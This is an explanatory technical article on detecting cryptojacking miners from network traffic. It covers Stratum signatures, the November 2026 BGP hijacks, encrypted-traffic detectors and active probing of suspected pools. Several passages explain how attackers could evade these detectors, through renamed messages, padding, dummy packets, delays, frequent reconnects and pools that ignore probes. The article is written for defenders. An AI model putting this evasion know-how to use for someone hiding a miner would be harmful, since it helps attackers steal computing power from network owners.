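A rule written for the Monero login won't match a Bitcoin-style `mining.subscribe` or an Ethereum-style `eth_submitLogin`, so detecting all three takes at least three rules. Within the Monero variant, a miner that leaves out the `agent` field escapes any rule that requires it. zeek-cryptomining doesn't cover the protocol that Bitcoin nodes use among themselves, so it can't detect a node that only relays blocks and transactions.

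Signatures also need upkeep, though less than lists. FortiGuard's *Monero.Cryptocurrency.Miner* shows that the security company Fortinet changed its signature for Monero miners twice in March 2025 alone. (The same page describes the miners' behaviour as "excessive bandwidth", which is strange for a program that needs about a megabyte a day.)

An attacker who runs both the miners and the pool can avoid detection by renaming the protocol's messages. Public pools require the standard messages, but the owner of a private pool can rename `login` to anything, as long as the miner and pool use the same name. XMRig's code is public, so this takes a few minutes. A person could still read the renamed messages, but no existing rule would match them.

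### The cost of reading every packet

A detector that uses signatures doesn't have to store the traffic, but it does have to examine it, which takes far more computing power than counting packets for a flow record. The detector can reduce this work by reading only the first few kilobytes of each connection, because the login comes first. But a miner may stay connected for days, and if the sensor restarts during that time, it won't see a login until the miner reconnects.

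Rules for later messages, such as `submit` and `job`, solve this problem, but the sensor has to read more traffic. These rules are especially useful when the sensor reads only a sample of packets. If it reads one packet in a thousand, it has a 0.1% chance of catching a given login, but about a 97% chance of catching at least one of the roughly 3,600 shares and jobs a typical miner exchanges with its pool in a day.

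### The hijacks of November 2026

Plain text also exposes miners to theft, and an attacker exploited this on a large scale in November 2026. *SECURITY ALERT*, published on 25 November by Braiins, which runs a Bitcoin pool, describes how the attacker diverted traffic between miners and pools, impersonated the pool, and gave the miners the attacker's own work. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) explains that the attacker forged announcements in the Border Gateway Protocol, which network operators use to tell each other which addresses they can reach.

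| Dates in November | Region | Episodes | Mining sites per episode | Hash rate diverted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 | Latin America, mostly Brazil and Argentina | 19 | 120–400 | 36–174 PH/s | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 | Brazil | 1 | 3 miners in the recorded traffic | not given | 3 minutes |
| 20 | mostly Europe | 4 | 1,050–1,600 | 0.6–1.9 EH/s | 6–49 minutes |

One PH/s is a million billion hashes per second, and one EH/s is a thousand times that. Despite this computing power, the diverted rewards came to less than $17,000, according to EconoTimes. Braiins says an attacker took about $83,000 in 2014 with the same routing trick.

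The first clue to the attack was an unusually high share difficulty. Three machines in Brazil lost their connection, reconnected to what looked like the same server, and received difficulties that rose to 536,870,912. By Recabarren and Carbunar's formula, a machine making 100 trillion attempts per second, roughly the speed of this model, would need over six hours to find one such share. A likely explanation is that the attacker was passing on jobs from a real pool, which treated all the hijacked machines as a single miner. At a combined 174 PH/s, the machines would have found a share about every 13 seconds.

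Recabarren and Carbunar built a small version of this attack nine years earlier. From a position between a miner and its pool, they inserted 342 jobs in five hours and took 72 of the resulting shares, 23 of which the pool credited to them.

### TLS and Stratum V2

Braiins advises miners to stop using any pool address that begins with `stratum+tcp://`, including backup addresses. It recommends either running the existing protocol over TLS or switching to Stratum V2. With TLS, the miner has to verify the pool's certificate, a signed statement of the server's identity. If it skips that check, an impostor can present its own certificate and steal the work the miner sends over the encrypted connection.

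Stratum V2 has encryption built in. When a miner connects, it and the pool each create a temporary pair of public and secret keys, exchange the public ones, and use the keys to calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. The pool also sends a certificate signed with its long-term key, and the miner checks the signature against a public key that its owner entered along with the pool's address. An impostor at the right IP address fails this check. Both sides then encrypt every message and reject any altered in transit. The messages themselves use a compact binary format, so even the decrypted text wouldn't contain the JSON names that current detection signatures match.

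For machines that support neither option, Braiins offers a small proxy that runs on the miner's own network and encrypts the traffic from there. A sensor between the machines and the proxy could still read the messages, but one at the gateway could not.

Few miners had taken any of these precautions by November 2026. Braiins estimates that the vast majority of Bitcoin's hash rate still used the unprotected protocol rather than Stratum V2 or TLS. Recabarren and Carbunar had argued that TLS required too much processing from pools, because handling 16,000 miners took a server about an extra hour a day. That seems a small burden, and it was probably never the main obstacle. Their AntMiner didn't support TLS, and until the hijacks most owners had little reason to replace equipment that worked.

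All the known victims were Bitcoin miners, so any effect on cryptojacking is a guess. Monero pools use a different variant of Stratum and are unlikely to switch to V2, which is designed for Bitcoin. But many of them already offer TLS, and the same routing attack would work on their unencrypted connections. If they responded by closing their plaintext ports, older malware that can't use TLS would stop earning, and newer malware would connect over TLS, which hides the word "login" from detection rules.

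## Recognising encrypted mining traffic by packet sizes and timing

When a miner and its pool use TLS, a sensor at the gateway can't read their messages, but it can still record each packet's size and timing. Several research groups have built detectors that rely almost entirely on these measurements. The detectors do well on traffic similar to what their builders recorded, but often do much worse on traffic from other sources.

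### What TLS leaves visible

TLS leaves packet sizes and timing visible, along with the addresses, port numbers and TCP flags. TCP flags are small markers that the two computers use to manage the connection.

At the start of an encrypted connection, most programs send the server's name unencrypted so that a machine hosting several sites can choose the right certificate. A defender can compare that name with a list of mining pools, but a miner can omit the name. The server's certificate is also readable in TLS 1.2, but TLS 1.3 encrypts it.

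Encryption barely changes the length of a message. Current versions of TLS typically add a fixed overhead of 20 to 30 bytes, so two messages of equal length are still equal in length after encryption. TLS 1.3 allows programs to disguise the length with padding, but few do.

### Why mining traffic keeps its pattern

Mining traffic consists of the same few messages, repeated for hours. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows a session in which a job arrives in a 302-byte packet and the miner acknowledges it with an empty 66-byte packet. Each share then produces four packets, which are the share itself (217 bytes), an acknowledgement (66), the pool's confirmation (105) and another acknowledgement (66). These four average about 114 bytes, close to the 105 to 110 that Veselý and Žádník found in more than half of their mining groups.

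Most web applications fill their larger packets to the usual limit of about 1,500 bytes. Mining messages are less than half that size, and Feng and colleagues point out that neither the pool nor the miner can hold messages back to send them together, because jobs and shares go out of date.

Jobs follow the blockchain, while shares depend on the hash rate and the difficulty. Both arrive at irregular intervals. If a miner finds a share every 30 seconds on average, 37% of the waits are longer than 30 seconds and 5% are longer than 90. But the distribution of waits is predictable, so a detector can look for that distribution instead of a fixed interval. Mining traffic also continues when nobody is using the computer, whereas web browsing stops.

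The mining connections that Xi and colleagues found at a university gateway lasted 1.9 hours on average.

### How CJ-Sniffer tests a connection

Feng and colleagues' detector, CJ-Sniffer, needs only the time, size, addresses, ports and protocol of each packet. It discards packets that carry no data, groups the rest by connection, and applies a size filter. A connection passes if most of its packets are of a size typical of mining, most outbound packets are about the same size, and most inbound packets fall within one narrow size range. The filter quickly removes downloads and video, but it lets through some harmless traffic, such as DNS lookups and the messages computers use to set their clocks.

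CJ-Sniffer then examines the timing with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same source. It measures the intervals between inbound packets and compares them with intervals from known mining traffic. For any length of time *x*, let *F(x)* be the fraction of the connection's intervals that are no longer than *x*, and let *G(x)* be the same fraction for the known mining traffic. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

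D = maximum over all *x* of |F(x) − G(x)|

CJ-Sniffer labels the connection as mining if *D* is no larger than this threshold:

threshold = √[ −ln(α/2) × (1 + m/n) ÷ 2m ]

Here *m* is the number of intervals from the connection, *n* is the number from the known mining traffic, and *α* is the significance level, the probability that the test rejects a connection that follows the mining pattern. Feng and colleagues set *α* to 0.10.

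For a connection with 160 intervals and a reference sample so large that *m/n* is practically zero, the threshold is √(−ln(0.05)/320) ≈ √0.00936 ≈ 0.097. The connection counts as mining if *F* and *G* never differ by more than 9.7 percentage points.

For example, suppose half of the intervals in the reference sample are shorter than 20 seconds. If 45% of the connection's intervals are that short, the gap at that point is 0.05, which is small enough. A program that contacts its server exactly every 20 seconds has no intervals shorter than that, so the gap is 0.5 and the test rejects it.

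### Why a match is weak evidence

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can find a difference between two samples, but it can't prove that they come from the same source. A connection passes when the test doesn't find a large enough difference, and with few intervals the test rarely finds one.

| Intervals from the connection | Largest gap that still counts as mining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.19 |
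| 80 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 |

With ten intervals, a harmless program's traffic can differ from mining traffic by 39 percentage points and still be classified as mining. With a thousand, the test is strict enough that it may reject real mining if the pool differs slightly from those in the reference sample. Watching a connection for longer therefore reduces false alarms but may not reduce missed miners.

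A higher significance level *α* makes CJ-Sniffer stricter, so Feng and colleagues chose a fairly high value to limit false alarms. In theory, the test then misses about one mining connection in ten, however long it monitors the traffic. Their reported miss rates are often lower, possibly because the program compares *F* and *G* only at evenly spaced points and so can overlook the widest gap.

### CJ-Sniffer's results

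Feng and colleagues recorded about 750 hours of mining on laptops, desktops, servers and graphics cards. For comparison, they captured 316 GB of other traffic, containing about 35,100 connections, from their laboratory and campus networks. They used around 200 hours of the mining traffic as the reference sample and divided the test data into seven groups by hash rate.

CJ-Sniffer needed about 160 packets to classify 95% of connections correctly and about 200 to reach 97%. Three of the seven groups show how the share of mining connections it missed changed with observation time:

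| Hash rate | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 55 minutes | 65 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H/s | 51% | 41% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| 2,000 H/s | 48% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| 3,500 H/s | 16% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Faster machines send more packets, so CJ-Sniffer can classify them sooner. The false-positive rate reached 21% in the slowest group after five minutes but was never above 1% from 25 minutes onwards. Feng and colleagues write that 55 minutes of traffic is enough to eliminate misses, but their figures show a miss rate of up to 8% at that point.

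They also say that a machine faster than 2,000 H/s produces the necessary 160 packets within 15 minutes, but that depends on the pool. If the pool adjusts the difficulty so that the machine finds a share every 30 seconds, the shares, confirmations and jobs total about 4.5 packets a minute, so 160 packets take about 36 minutes. Only about 90 of them would be inbound, which raises the threshold from 0.097 to 0.13.

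The test data contained a little over 20 times as much harmless traffic as mining traffic. In Veselý and Žádník's 15-minute sample, harmless groups outnumbered mining groups by about 1,300 to one. At that ratio, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 13 false alarms for every mining group.

CJ-Sniffer also recognised traffic from six other proof-of-work currencies, with recall between 88% and 100%, although its reference sample came from Monero. It found only 12% of the traffic from Chia, a currency whose miners compete using disk space instead of calculations.

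On a 10 Gbps link, an ordinary desktop computer took less than a quarter of a second to analyse a batch of 200 packets. However, the sensor has to record the time of every packet. Feng and colleagues recommend collecting the data with sFlow, which network operators often set to sample only some packets. If it sampled one packet in a thousand, collecting 160 packets from a typical miner would take over three weeks, and the intervals between them would no longer show the session's timing pattern.

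### Separating hijacked machines from willing miners

In a third step, CJ-Sniffer attempts to distinguish hijacked machines from willing miners, based on the idea that a hijacked machine's hash rate is less steady. An attacker's program often runs at low priority, slows down to avoid attention, or stops when the user closes the browser it runs in, so the machine sends its shares at less regular intervals. CJ-Sniffer passes the intervals between outbound packets, five at a time, to an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

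The method works well only when other programs are keeping the machine busy. When they used 40% or more of the computer's capacity, the detector recognised at least 91% of the cryptojacking traffic. At 30% it recognised 52%, and on an otherwise idle machine only about 9%. In these tests it wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of willing miners.

Feng and colleagues consider the failure on idle machines less serious because the mining doesn't slow down anyone's work. But the attacker still has access to the machine, and an idle server is an ideal place to mine, so a steady stream of shares is no reason to close an investigation. The method may also mistake a willing miner for a hijacked one if the user regularly plays games while mining.

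### Detecting miners from flow records

*Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements*, by Zayuelas i Muñoz, Suárez-Varela and Barlet-Ros, uses averages calculated from flow records, as Veselý and Žádník do. Its eight figures are packets per second, bits per second and bits per packet in each direction, plus the ratios of inbound to outbound packets and bits. Its dataset combines 677 mining flows that the three researchers recorded themselves with about 1.8 million pairs of flows from a university. A payload signature had identified 14 of those pairs as mining.

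The best classifier, a decision tree, had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 96.3%, with about a dozen false alarms. Naive Bayes found 99.5% of the mining flows but raised over 160,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.4%. A third classifier labelled everything as harmless and still had an accuracy above 99%, because so little of the traffic was mining.

The tree's impressive result may come partly from telling the two sources of traffic apart, because nearly all the mining traffic came from the researchers' own machines and nearly all the harmless traffic came from the university. The researchers would also have counted any encrypted miners on the campus as harmless, because the signature couldn't identify them.

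One of their main clues, that pools sent about 20 times as much as miners in their data, may not apply to Monero. A Monero miner that submits a share of over 200 bytes every 30 seconds sends at least 800 bytes for each two-minute job, so its traffic should be much more balanced.

In *Detection of Cryptominers in the Wild*, Deelen (2019) tested flow statistics on real malware samples. Naive Bayes again found almost all the miners (98.11% recall), but most of its alerts were false (19.55% precision). Combining it with a second classifier raised precision to 99.69%, but the combination missed about half the miners (50.40% recall).

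### Matching packets to new blocks

A pool has to send new jobs when someone finds a block, and anyone can look up when that happened. The detector in *MineHunter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) looks for connections in which packets repeatedly arrive soon after new blocks.

A single match does not prove that a connection carries mining traffic. If a harmless connection receives a packet at random about once a minute, there is a 3% chance that one will arrive within two seconds of a given block, so ten matches in a row would be very unlikely. But on a busy connection that receives a packet every second, nearly every block has a match, so the detector must also account for the packet rate.

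MineHunter ran for a month at the network entrance to a large campus office building, processing over 28 terabytes of traffic with a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 99.7%. This is better evidence than a test on artificially mixed traffic, although one building may contain only a few kinds of miner.

When Xi and colleagues tested MineHunter on other recordings, its recall was 76.5% and its false-positive rate was 9.2%. They found that it had trouble with connections that carry few messages, because packets didn't consistently follow the blocks. Feng and colleagues estimate that MineHunter needs about two hours of traffic to match the accuracy their program reaches in 15 minutes.

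### Miners unlike those in the training data

A detector for encrypted traffic is most useful if it can recognise miners that nobody has recorded before. Wei, Huang and colleagues, in *Cryptomining Traffic Detection via Statistical Filtering and Deep Learning*, trained several detectors on four public traffic datasets and tested them on separate recordings. These included mining on three public pools and on an imitation pool that the researchers ran. Three standard classifiers missed less than 0.1% of the mining samples during training, but between 17% and 32% of those in the new recordings.

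The researchers' own detector has two stages. A simple statistical filter calculates 57 figures for each connection and discards traffic that is clearly not mining. The rest goes to an LSTM, which receives the size, TCP flags and time of each packet, whereas CJ-Sniffer's network receives the intervals between packets. The program converts each time into 64 numbers, which work like the hands of 32 clocks running at different speeds. The fastest goes round in a few thousandths of a second and the slowest in about 67 seconds. Two packets 20 seconds apart therefore always differ in the same way, however many other packets come between them.

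Each sample was 25 packets long, or about three minutes of typical mining. The complete detector found 531 of the 545 mining samples in the new recordings and wrongly flagged 11 of the 11,215 other samples, a precision of 98%. If the same error rates held for Veselý and Žádník's network, where mining was much rarer, the precision would be about 43%. A person could check that many alerts, but automatically blocking every flagged connection would cut off a lot of harmless traffic.

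Some other detectors are even quicker. The study *real time detection of cryptocurrency mining behavior* reports an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.04% from the first 40 seconds of a connection and 98.22% from the first two minutes. Such a detector must see the start of the connection, so it can't detect a miner that connected before the sensor started.

### Which features survive outside the laboratory

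Researchers disagree about which parts of the pattern remain recognisable on an unfamiliar network. Feng and colleagues believe inbound timing remains recognisable because the blockchain determines how often jobs arrive on any network. They expect a model trained on one network to work on another without retraining.

Xi and colleagues tested this and found that inbound timing varied widely from one mining setup to another. This is partly because a pool sends a confirmation for every share, so the timing depends on the miner's speed and the share difficulty as well as on the blockchain. In their tests, CJ-Sniffer had 84.4% recall and 79.2% precision on ordinary mining. When they compared each connection with all their mining samples instead of a fifth of them, precision fell to 53.5%, because harmless connections had more chances to resemble a sample.

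MineShark, a detector by Xi and colleagues, relies on the order of the messages rather than on timing alone. A share always comes before its confirmation, whatever the currency or the machine, so MineShark looks for repeating sequences of packet sizes and intervals.

Wei and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing one version of their network that received only the packet times and another that received only the sizes and flags. On the new recordings, the times-only version missed 0.4% of the mining and the other missed 4.0%. But the times-only version raised twice as many false alarms, so the sizes are useful too.

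Wei and colleagues also tested the competing methods, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test wrongly flagged 21% of harmless samples and missed 23% of the mining. These error rates show how the test performs on short samples, but they aren't a fair measure of CJ-Sniffer as its developers designed it. A sample of 25 packets provides at most 24 intervals. With so few intervals, and at the 0.01 significance level that Wei and colleagues chose, the test would accept a gap of up to 0.33 between the distributions.

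When they trained MineShark's network on their own data, it missed more than half of the mining in the new recordings. With its developers' original training, the same network missed 4.4%. Both versions used the same features, so the difference must come from the training. A defender choosing between these detectors should probably check which pools, currencies and machines were in the training data before comparing features. The defender can't learn this from a high score on a test set with about as much mining as ordinary traffic, like the 0.99 that *CryptoCatch* reports.

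### Padding, dummy packets and delays

Feng and colleagues argue that cryptojackers can't easily disguise their traffic, because public pools require the standard protocol and private pools are too small to be worthwhile. But a small pool only makes income less regular, which an attacker with many machines can tolerate. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) argues that network detectors are relatively easy to evade, since changing how a miner communicates with its pool takes much less work than changing the mining algorithm. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) found that even an ordinary VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel, tends to make packets larger and shorten the gaps between them.

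Xi et al. and Wei et al. each tested detectors on traffic they had altered by padding packets with extra bytes, inserting dummy packets and splitting large packets into smaller ones. The table gives the recall before and after all three changes.

| Detector | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJ-Sniffer | Xi and colleagues | 41% | 33% |
| MineHunter | Xi and colleagues | 77% | 76% |
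| MineShark | Xi and colleagues | 99% | 91% |
| MineShark, original training | Wei and colleagues | 96% | 85% |
| Wei and colleagues' network | Wei and colleagues | 98% | 62% |

CJ-Sniffer's recall was already low because this test also included mining through proxies. MineHunter's results hardly changed, probably because the pool still sent jobs when new blocks appeared.

Wei and colleagues' network performed worse because the dummy packets took up much of its 25-packet window. When they removed empty packets before the analysis, the network missed only 0.7% of the mining. But their dummy packets were easy to remove because they contained no data. Over TLS, a sensor couldn't distinguish a dummy message that did contain data from a real one. An attacker might not need a private pool to send such messages, since many public pools accept `keepalived` messages and a miner could send extra ones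 at random.

Neither test included deliberate delays. Wei and colleagues argue that delays cost a miner money, but short ones cost fairly little. If a Monero miner saved up its shares and sent them every 20 seconds, each share would wait ten seconds on average, and a new block would make about 8% of them worthless. An attacker who doesn't pay for the electricity might accept that loss. Batching would disrupt the timing of both the shares and the pool's confirmations, but a public pool would still send a new job soon after each block.

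## Confirming that a suspicious server is a mining pool

Packet sizes and timing can show that a connection resembles mining, but on most networks the majority of such connections are harmless. A defender can check each suspicious server by connecting to it as a miner would, as Veselý and Žádník's program does. This method, called active probing, takes a fraction of a second per probe and can remove nearly all the false alarms. It doesn't find miners that the detector missed, and some pools don't respond to unknown clients.

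### How rarity lowers precision

The classifier in *CryptoCatch* scored 0.99 for both precision and recall on balanced data. The researchers then tested a faster version, which used ten features instead of 231, on six hours of encrypted traffic from a campus network. The capture contained 28,074 connections, including 150 mining connections that the researchers had generated themselves.

At a sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150 mining connections and wrongly flagged about 1,075 of the 27,924 others (3.85%). Only 11% of the connections it flagged were mining.

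Recall also fell, from 99% in the earlier tests to 88%. Rarity can't explain that, because recall depends only on the mining connections. The new mining traffic was probably a little different from the training data. The drop in precision, on the other hand, is almost entirely due to rarity:

precision = r × p ÷ [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the share of connections that are mining, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table uses the campus results (*r* = 0.88 and *f* = 0.0385) and varies only *p*. The last column shows the false-positive rate at which half of the alerts would be correct.

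| Harmless connections per mining connection | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced data) | 96% | 88% |
| 186 (the campus capture) | 11% | 0.47% |
| 1,300 (Veselý and Žádník's sample) | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| 100,000 (ten miners in a million connections) | 0.02% | 0.0009% |

The researchers chose how many miners to run, and even the 11% partly reflects that choice. The same classifier would do worse on a campus with fewer miners.

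Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flagged around one harmless event in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. With 88% recall, even a detector with the lower rate would have a precision of only about 40% on Veselý and Žádník's network.

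A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more miners. In the campus test, the setting with the best balance of precision and recall found 130 mining connections, only two fewer than the more sensitive setting.

### The steps of a probe

The detector supplies a list of suspicious addresses and ports. For each one, the probing program does the following:

1. It opens a TCP connection. If that fails, the probe gives no result.
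2. It sends the opening message of one Stratum variant and waits for a reply.
3. It repeats this for the other variants, both in plain text and over TLS. With three variants, that makes six probes.
4. It compares any reply with those that real pools send.

*CryptoCatch* adds a fourth variant for miners that run inside a web page. These miners use WebSocket, a protocol that lets a page keep a connection to its server open.

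The replies differ between variants:

| Variant | Typical reply if the pool accepts the message | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | subscription details, including `mining.notify` | "Not supported" |
| Ethereum | `"result": true` | "Invalid login" |
| Monero | a first job, with its `blob` and `target` | "Invalid address" |

An error message can identify a pool almost as well as a job can. If the probe sends a Monero wallet address to a pool for another currency, the pool rejects the address, but a web server would have no reason to check it. One error message that Zhang and colleagues collected is a request to update an old version of XMRig to handle Monero's new algorithm.

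The program has to read the replies carefully because other services also answer in JSON. CryptoCatch looks for common fields such as `id`, `result` and `error`. But an Electrum wallet server also rejects a mining message with an `id` and an `error`, so a check of field names alone could wrongly identify it as a Monero pool. Some servers send back whatever they receive.

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter method. They first accept only servers whose reply contains all the fields of a successful reply. Then they collect the error codes and messages that these confirmed pools send and accept any other server that returns the same ones. Electrum's "unknown method" error would fail this test unless a confirmed pool used the same code and wording.

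### How many pools answered

*CryptoCatch* probed 149 pool addresses, of which 124 belonged to large public pools, 16 to mining proxies and nine to private pools. It received a recognisable reply from 147.

The two that didn't answer belonged to browser-mining services. A website owner using such a service receives a token or site key and puts it in the page's mining script. The server checks this key when a browser connects and ignores messages with an unregistered key. A defender could copy the key from the script on the infected page, but would need a separate probe for each service.

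The result is weaker evidence about attackers' pools than about public ones, because the researchers set up all nine private pools and most of the proxies themselves, using publicly available software and mostly default settings. The list of public pools dates from November 2023, and Shi, Sun and colleagues had already reported the same 147 replies in *A Two-Stage Encrypted Cryptomining Traffic Detection Mechanism in Campus Network*. Every address in the set was a pool, so the test couldn't show how often probing misidentifies other servers as pools.

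In the campus capture, the researchers probed the servers behind all 1,207 alerts, and none of the harmless servers passed as a pool. Probing raised precision from 11% to 100%. Recall stayed at 88%, because the program had no reason to probe the servers behind the 18 connections it had missed. Some of those misses may not matter, because one detected connection to a pool is enough to trace the other machines that use it.

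Probing is also fast. A pool typically replied within 75 to 120 milliseconds, and a probe that got no reply took at most 255 milliseconds. Even if run one after another, 1,207 probes would take about five minutes.

### How MineShark chooses its suspects

A large network produces too many alerts to probe them all. Xi and colleagues built MineShark to reduce the number of alerts before probing. They ran it at a university gateway that carried an average of 7 billion bits per second and 3.2 million simultaneous connections.

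MineShark examines each connection in windows of 50 packets. It arranges each window in a table, with the packets in order across the columns and four rows: the sizes of inbound packets, the sizes of outbound packets, and the delays between packets in each direction. A convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the table, then scores how closely the window resembles mining traffic. If any window scores above the threshold, MineShark treats the whole connection as suspicious. A window takes about 11 minutes to fill if the miner sends a share every 30 seconds.

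Xi and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall to get a network fast enough for the campus traffic, which averaged 1.3 million packets per second. On their slides, the convolutional network processed 1.5 million packets per second with 97.3% recall, while an LSTM processed only 1.0 million with 98.0% recall.

Once a connection is suspicious, MineShark searches up to 20 of its packets for mining keywords. This confirms unencrypted mining immediately.

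MineShark groups the remaining suspicious connections by the outside server they contact. A popular website may have thousands of visitors, and a few minutes of someone's visit will occasionally resemble mining by chance, but connections to a pool resemble mining in window after window. MineShark therefore drops a server if more than 90% of its suspicious connections matched in only one window. If 48 out of 50 suspicious connections to a video site matched only once, that would be 96%, and MineShark would drop the site.

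Xi and colleagues report that this filter cut the daily total from the order of 100,000 alarms to about 100 servers. Part of that reduction comes from counting servers instead of connections, but a list of 100 is still short enough for a person or a probing program to check.

MineShark then ranks the remaining servers by three features:

- The longest connection to the server. Mining usually lasts for hours, while 74% of suspicious connections ended within ten minutes.
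- The combined score of its connections, reduced if many of them matched only once.
- The number of different internal addresses that contacted it within two hours. For pools this was never more than two, whereas most harmless servers had more visitors.

The last feature depends on how attackers behave. If someone infected 200 machines on the same network and pointed them all at one pool, the pool would have as many visitors as a popular website and would move down the list, though the other two features would still suggest that it was a pool.

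### Probing and retraining

MineShark probes about 100 servers a day, once each, on ports that pools commonly use. When it confirms a pool, it looks up related domain names and tests the servers behind them. In one case it found an unencrypted pool and traced its address to a subdomain. Two other subdomains of the same domain led to two more pools, which it added to the list before any machine on campus had contacted them.

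Two days later, MineShark flagged encrypted connections to another server, which didn't answer the probe. The server shared a parent domain with the first pool, so MineShark tried the ports it had seen on that pool, and this time the server answered. The researchers traced the first failure to a mistake in their own TLS settings. Without the link to a known domain, they might have dismissed a real pool.

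Such links are common. About 31% of the pool addresses had more than one open port, and 41% belonged to the five largest groups of related domains. MineShark followed these links to build a list of additional pools, which was 69% longer than the list of pools that campus machines had contacted.

The confirmed cases also served as training data. Roughly every six weeks, the researchers retrained the network on mining traffic it had recognised poorly and on harmless connections that had scored higher and lasted longer than the average mining connection. If a new version found too few new pools in its first three weeks, or raised more alarms than the rest of the system could check, they restored the previous version.

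Their offline tests suggest that this helped. The original network had a recall of 98.9% on the researchers' own recordings, but only 82.3% when they added mining traffic from the deployment to the test set. Training on successive batches of that traffic raised recall to 93.3%, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.7%.

The update of 13 July 2023 had a much larger effect. The share of traffic that raised an alarm rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, and the number of mining addresses that MineShark discovered tripled. Eleven times as many alarms would have been unmanageable for a detector without a confirmation step, but the increase was worthwhile for MineShark because a single processor core could filter out more than 500,000 false alarms a day. The same version had a false-positive rate of 0.1% in offline tests, so those tests did not predict the increase in alarms on live traffic.

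### Ten months on a campus network

MineShark ran from 1 March to 31 December 2023 and analysed 99.8% of the traffic. It found 105 pool addresses, and 17.6% of the mining connections it recorded were encrypted. It removed over 99.3% of false alarms automatically.

The university also had commercial detection systems, which blocked the pools they found. MineShark was not permitted to block anything, so Xi and colleagues could measure how long each pool remained reachable after MineShark first detected it. Pools remained reachable for an average of five days for unencrypted mining and 19 days for encrypted mining. The commercial systems never detected 13 of the pool addresses, one of which stayed active for 98 days.

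Encryption explains much of the delay. About 69% of the encrypted pools used TLS 1.3, which hides the server's certificate. Half of those that used the older version had no recognisable mining terms in their certificates' domain names.

Xi and colleagues state that MineShark was faster than the commercial systems for all 105 addresses. This result was almost inevitable, because if a commercial system blocked a pool first, MineShark had no working connection to analyse and the pool couldn't be among the 105. The result shows that MineShark found many pools that the other systems had missed or found late, but not that it was faster overall.

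They also compared their results with VirusTotal, a service that combines reports from dozens of antivirus companies. When MineShark found the addresses, VirusTotal had not yet linked 71.6% of them to mining. It linked 33.3% of the addresses later, and had still not linked the other 38.3% when the researchers submitted their paper. A clean report from VirusTotal is therefore weak evidence that a server is harmless. Its address report listed 24 of the pools as clean, although 12 of them had visible links to mining, such as a domain name containing "xmr" or "pool".

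### What MineShark may have missed

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that MineShark's true recall can't be calculated from this deployment, because nobody knows how many mining connections the traffic contained. They can show that an update found more pools than the previous version, but not how many pools remained undetected.

Running two detectors side by side can sometimes provide an estimate of recall. Suppose detector A finds 40 pools and detector B, working independently, finds 30 of those 40. B's recall is then probably around 75%. This wasn't possible on the campus, because the commercial systems cut off each pool they found before MineShark could find it too. The researchers could also have run their own miners on the network and counted how many MineShark caught, but that would have measured its recall only for the kinds of mining they thought to try.

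MineShark's design suggests that it might overlook slow miners, because it normally discards a connection's data after 60 seconds without a packet. If shares arrive every 30 seconds on average and jobs every two minutes, about one gap in twelve is longer than 60 seconds, so a slow miner may rarely fill a window unless it sends `keepalived` messages in between.

The other is a miner that reconnects often. A connection that lasts 15 minutes fills only one window, and MineShark treats connections with a single match as harmless. An attacker who knew this could have every miner reconnect four times an hour and use TLS to avoid the keyword search. Xi and colleagues probe servers to guard against such mistakes, but they don't report how often probing identified a real pool that would otherwise have been missed. They also state that MineShark doesn't yet protect against attackers who design their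 traffic to evade its model.

### Pools that don't answer strangers

A reply in the right format is strong evidence that the server is a mining pool. A missing reply is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the probe may have used the wrong port or TLS settings, or the server may have been offline.

An operator can also configure a pool to ignore probes. *CryptoCatch* found that some private-pool software can refuse listed clients or cap the number of connections. If an attacker has 300 miners and sets the cap at 300, a probe gets no answer while they are all connected. Other pools could require a secret password or limit how often one address may connect. The software the researchers tested did none of this by default, and neither did most of the pools they studied. An attacker who writes a private version of the protocol wouldn't need any of these measures, because the server couldn't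 parse a standard probe.

A defender therefore shouldn't clear a high-ranking suspect just because it doesn't answer. It's better to try again later, from a different address and on other ports, and to examine the internal machine in the meantime.

A positive reply applies only to the port the probe tested. The same address may host a harmless website on another port.

### Permission and courtesy

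Probing sends unrequested messages to other people's servers, and because mining is rare, most of those people have nothing to do with it. Without any filtering, the campus test would have sent mining requests to the servers behind about 1,075 harmless connections to check 132 actual mining connections. MineShark filters connections before probing, which saves work and disturbs fewer uninvolved server owners.

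Xi and colleagues had approval from their university's IT centre and ethics board. They sent their probes from a dedicated machine that hosted a web page with their contact details, and tested confirmed pools once a day to see whether they were still running. Zhang and colleagues took similar precautions when they scanned the internet, and stated their purpose in the probe itself. Both groups report receiving no complaints.

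This openness makes the probes easier to evade. A pool operator who recognises the testing machine can block it, and even an anonymous probe may alert an attacker that someone is investigating. A company responding to a break-in may prefer to isolate the infected machine before probing the pool.

Whether it is legal to probe a suspected pool depends on the country. A probe doesn't guess passwords or exploit flaws, and public pools invite anyone to connect. But the owner of a private server hasn't invited connections, and a hosting company may treat repeated probes as abuse. An organisation should get legal advice and written approval before it starts probing, and should never submit shares, since that would be mining for the suspect.

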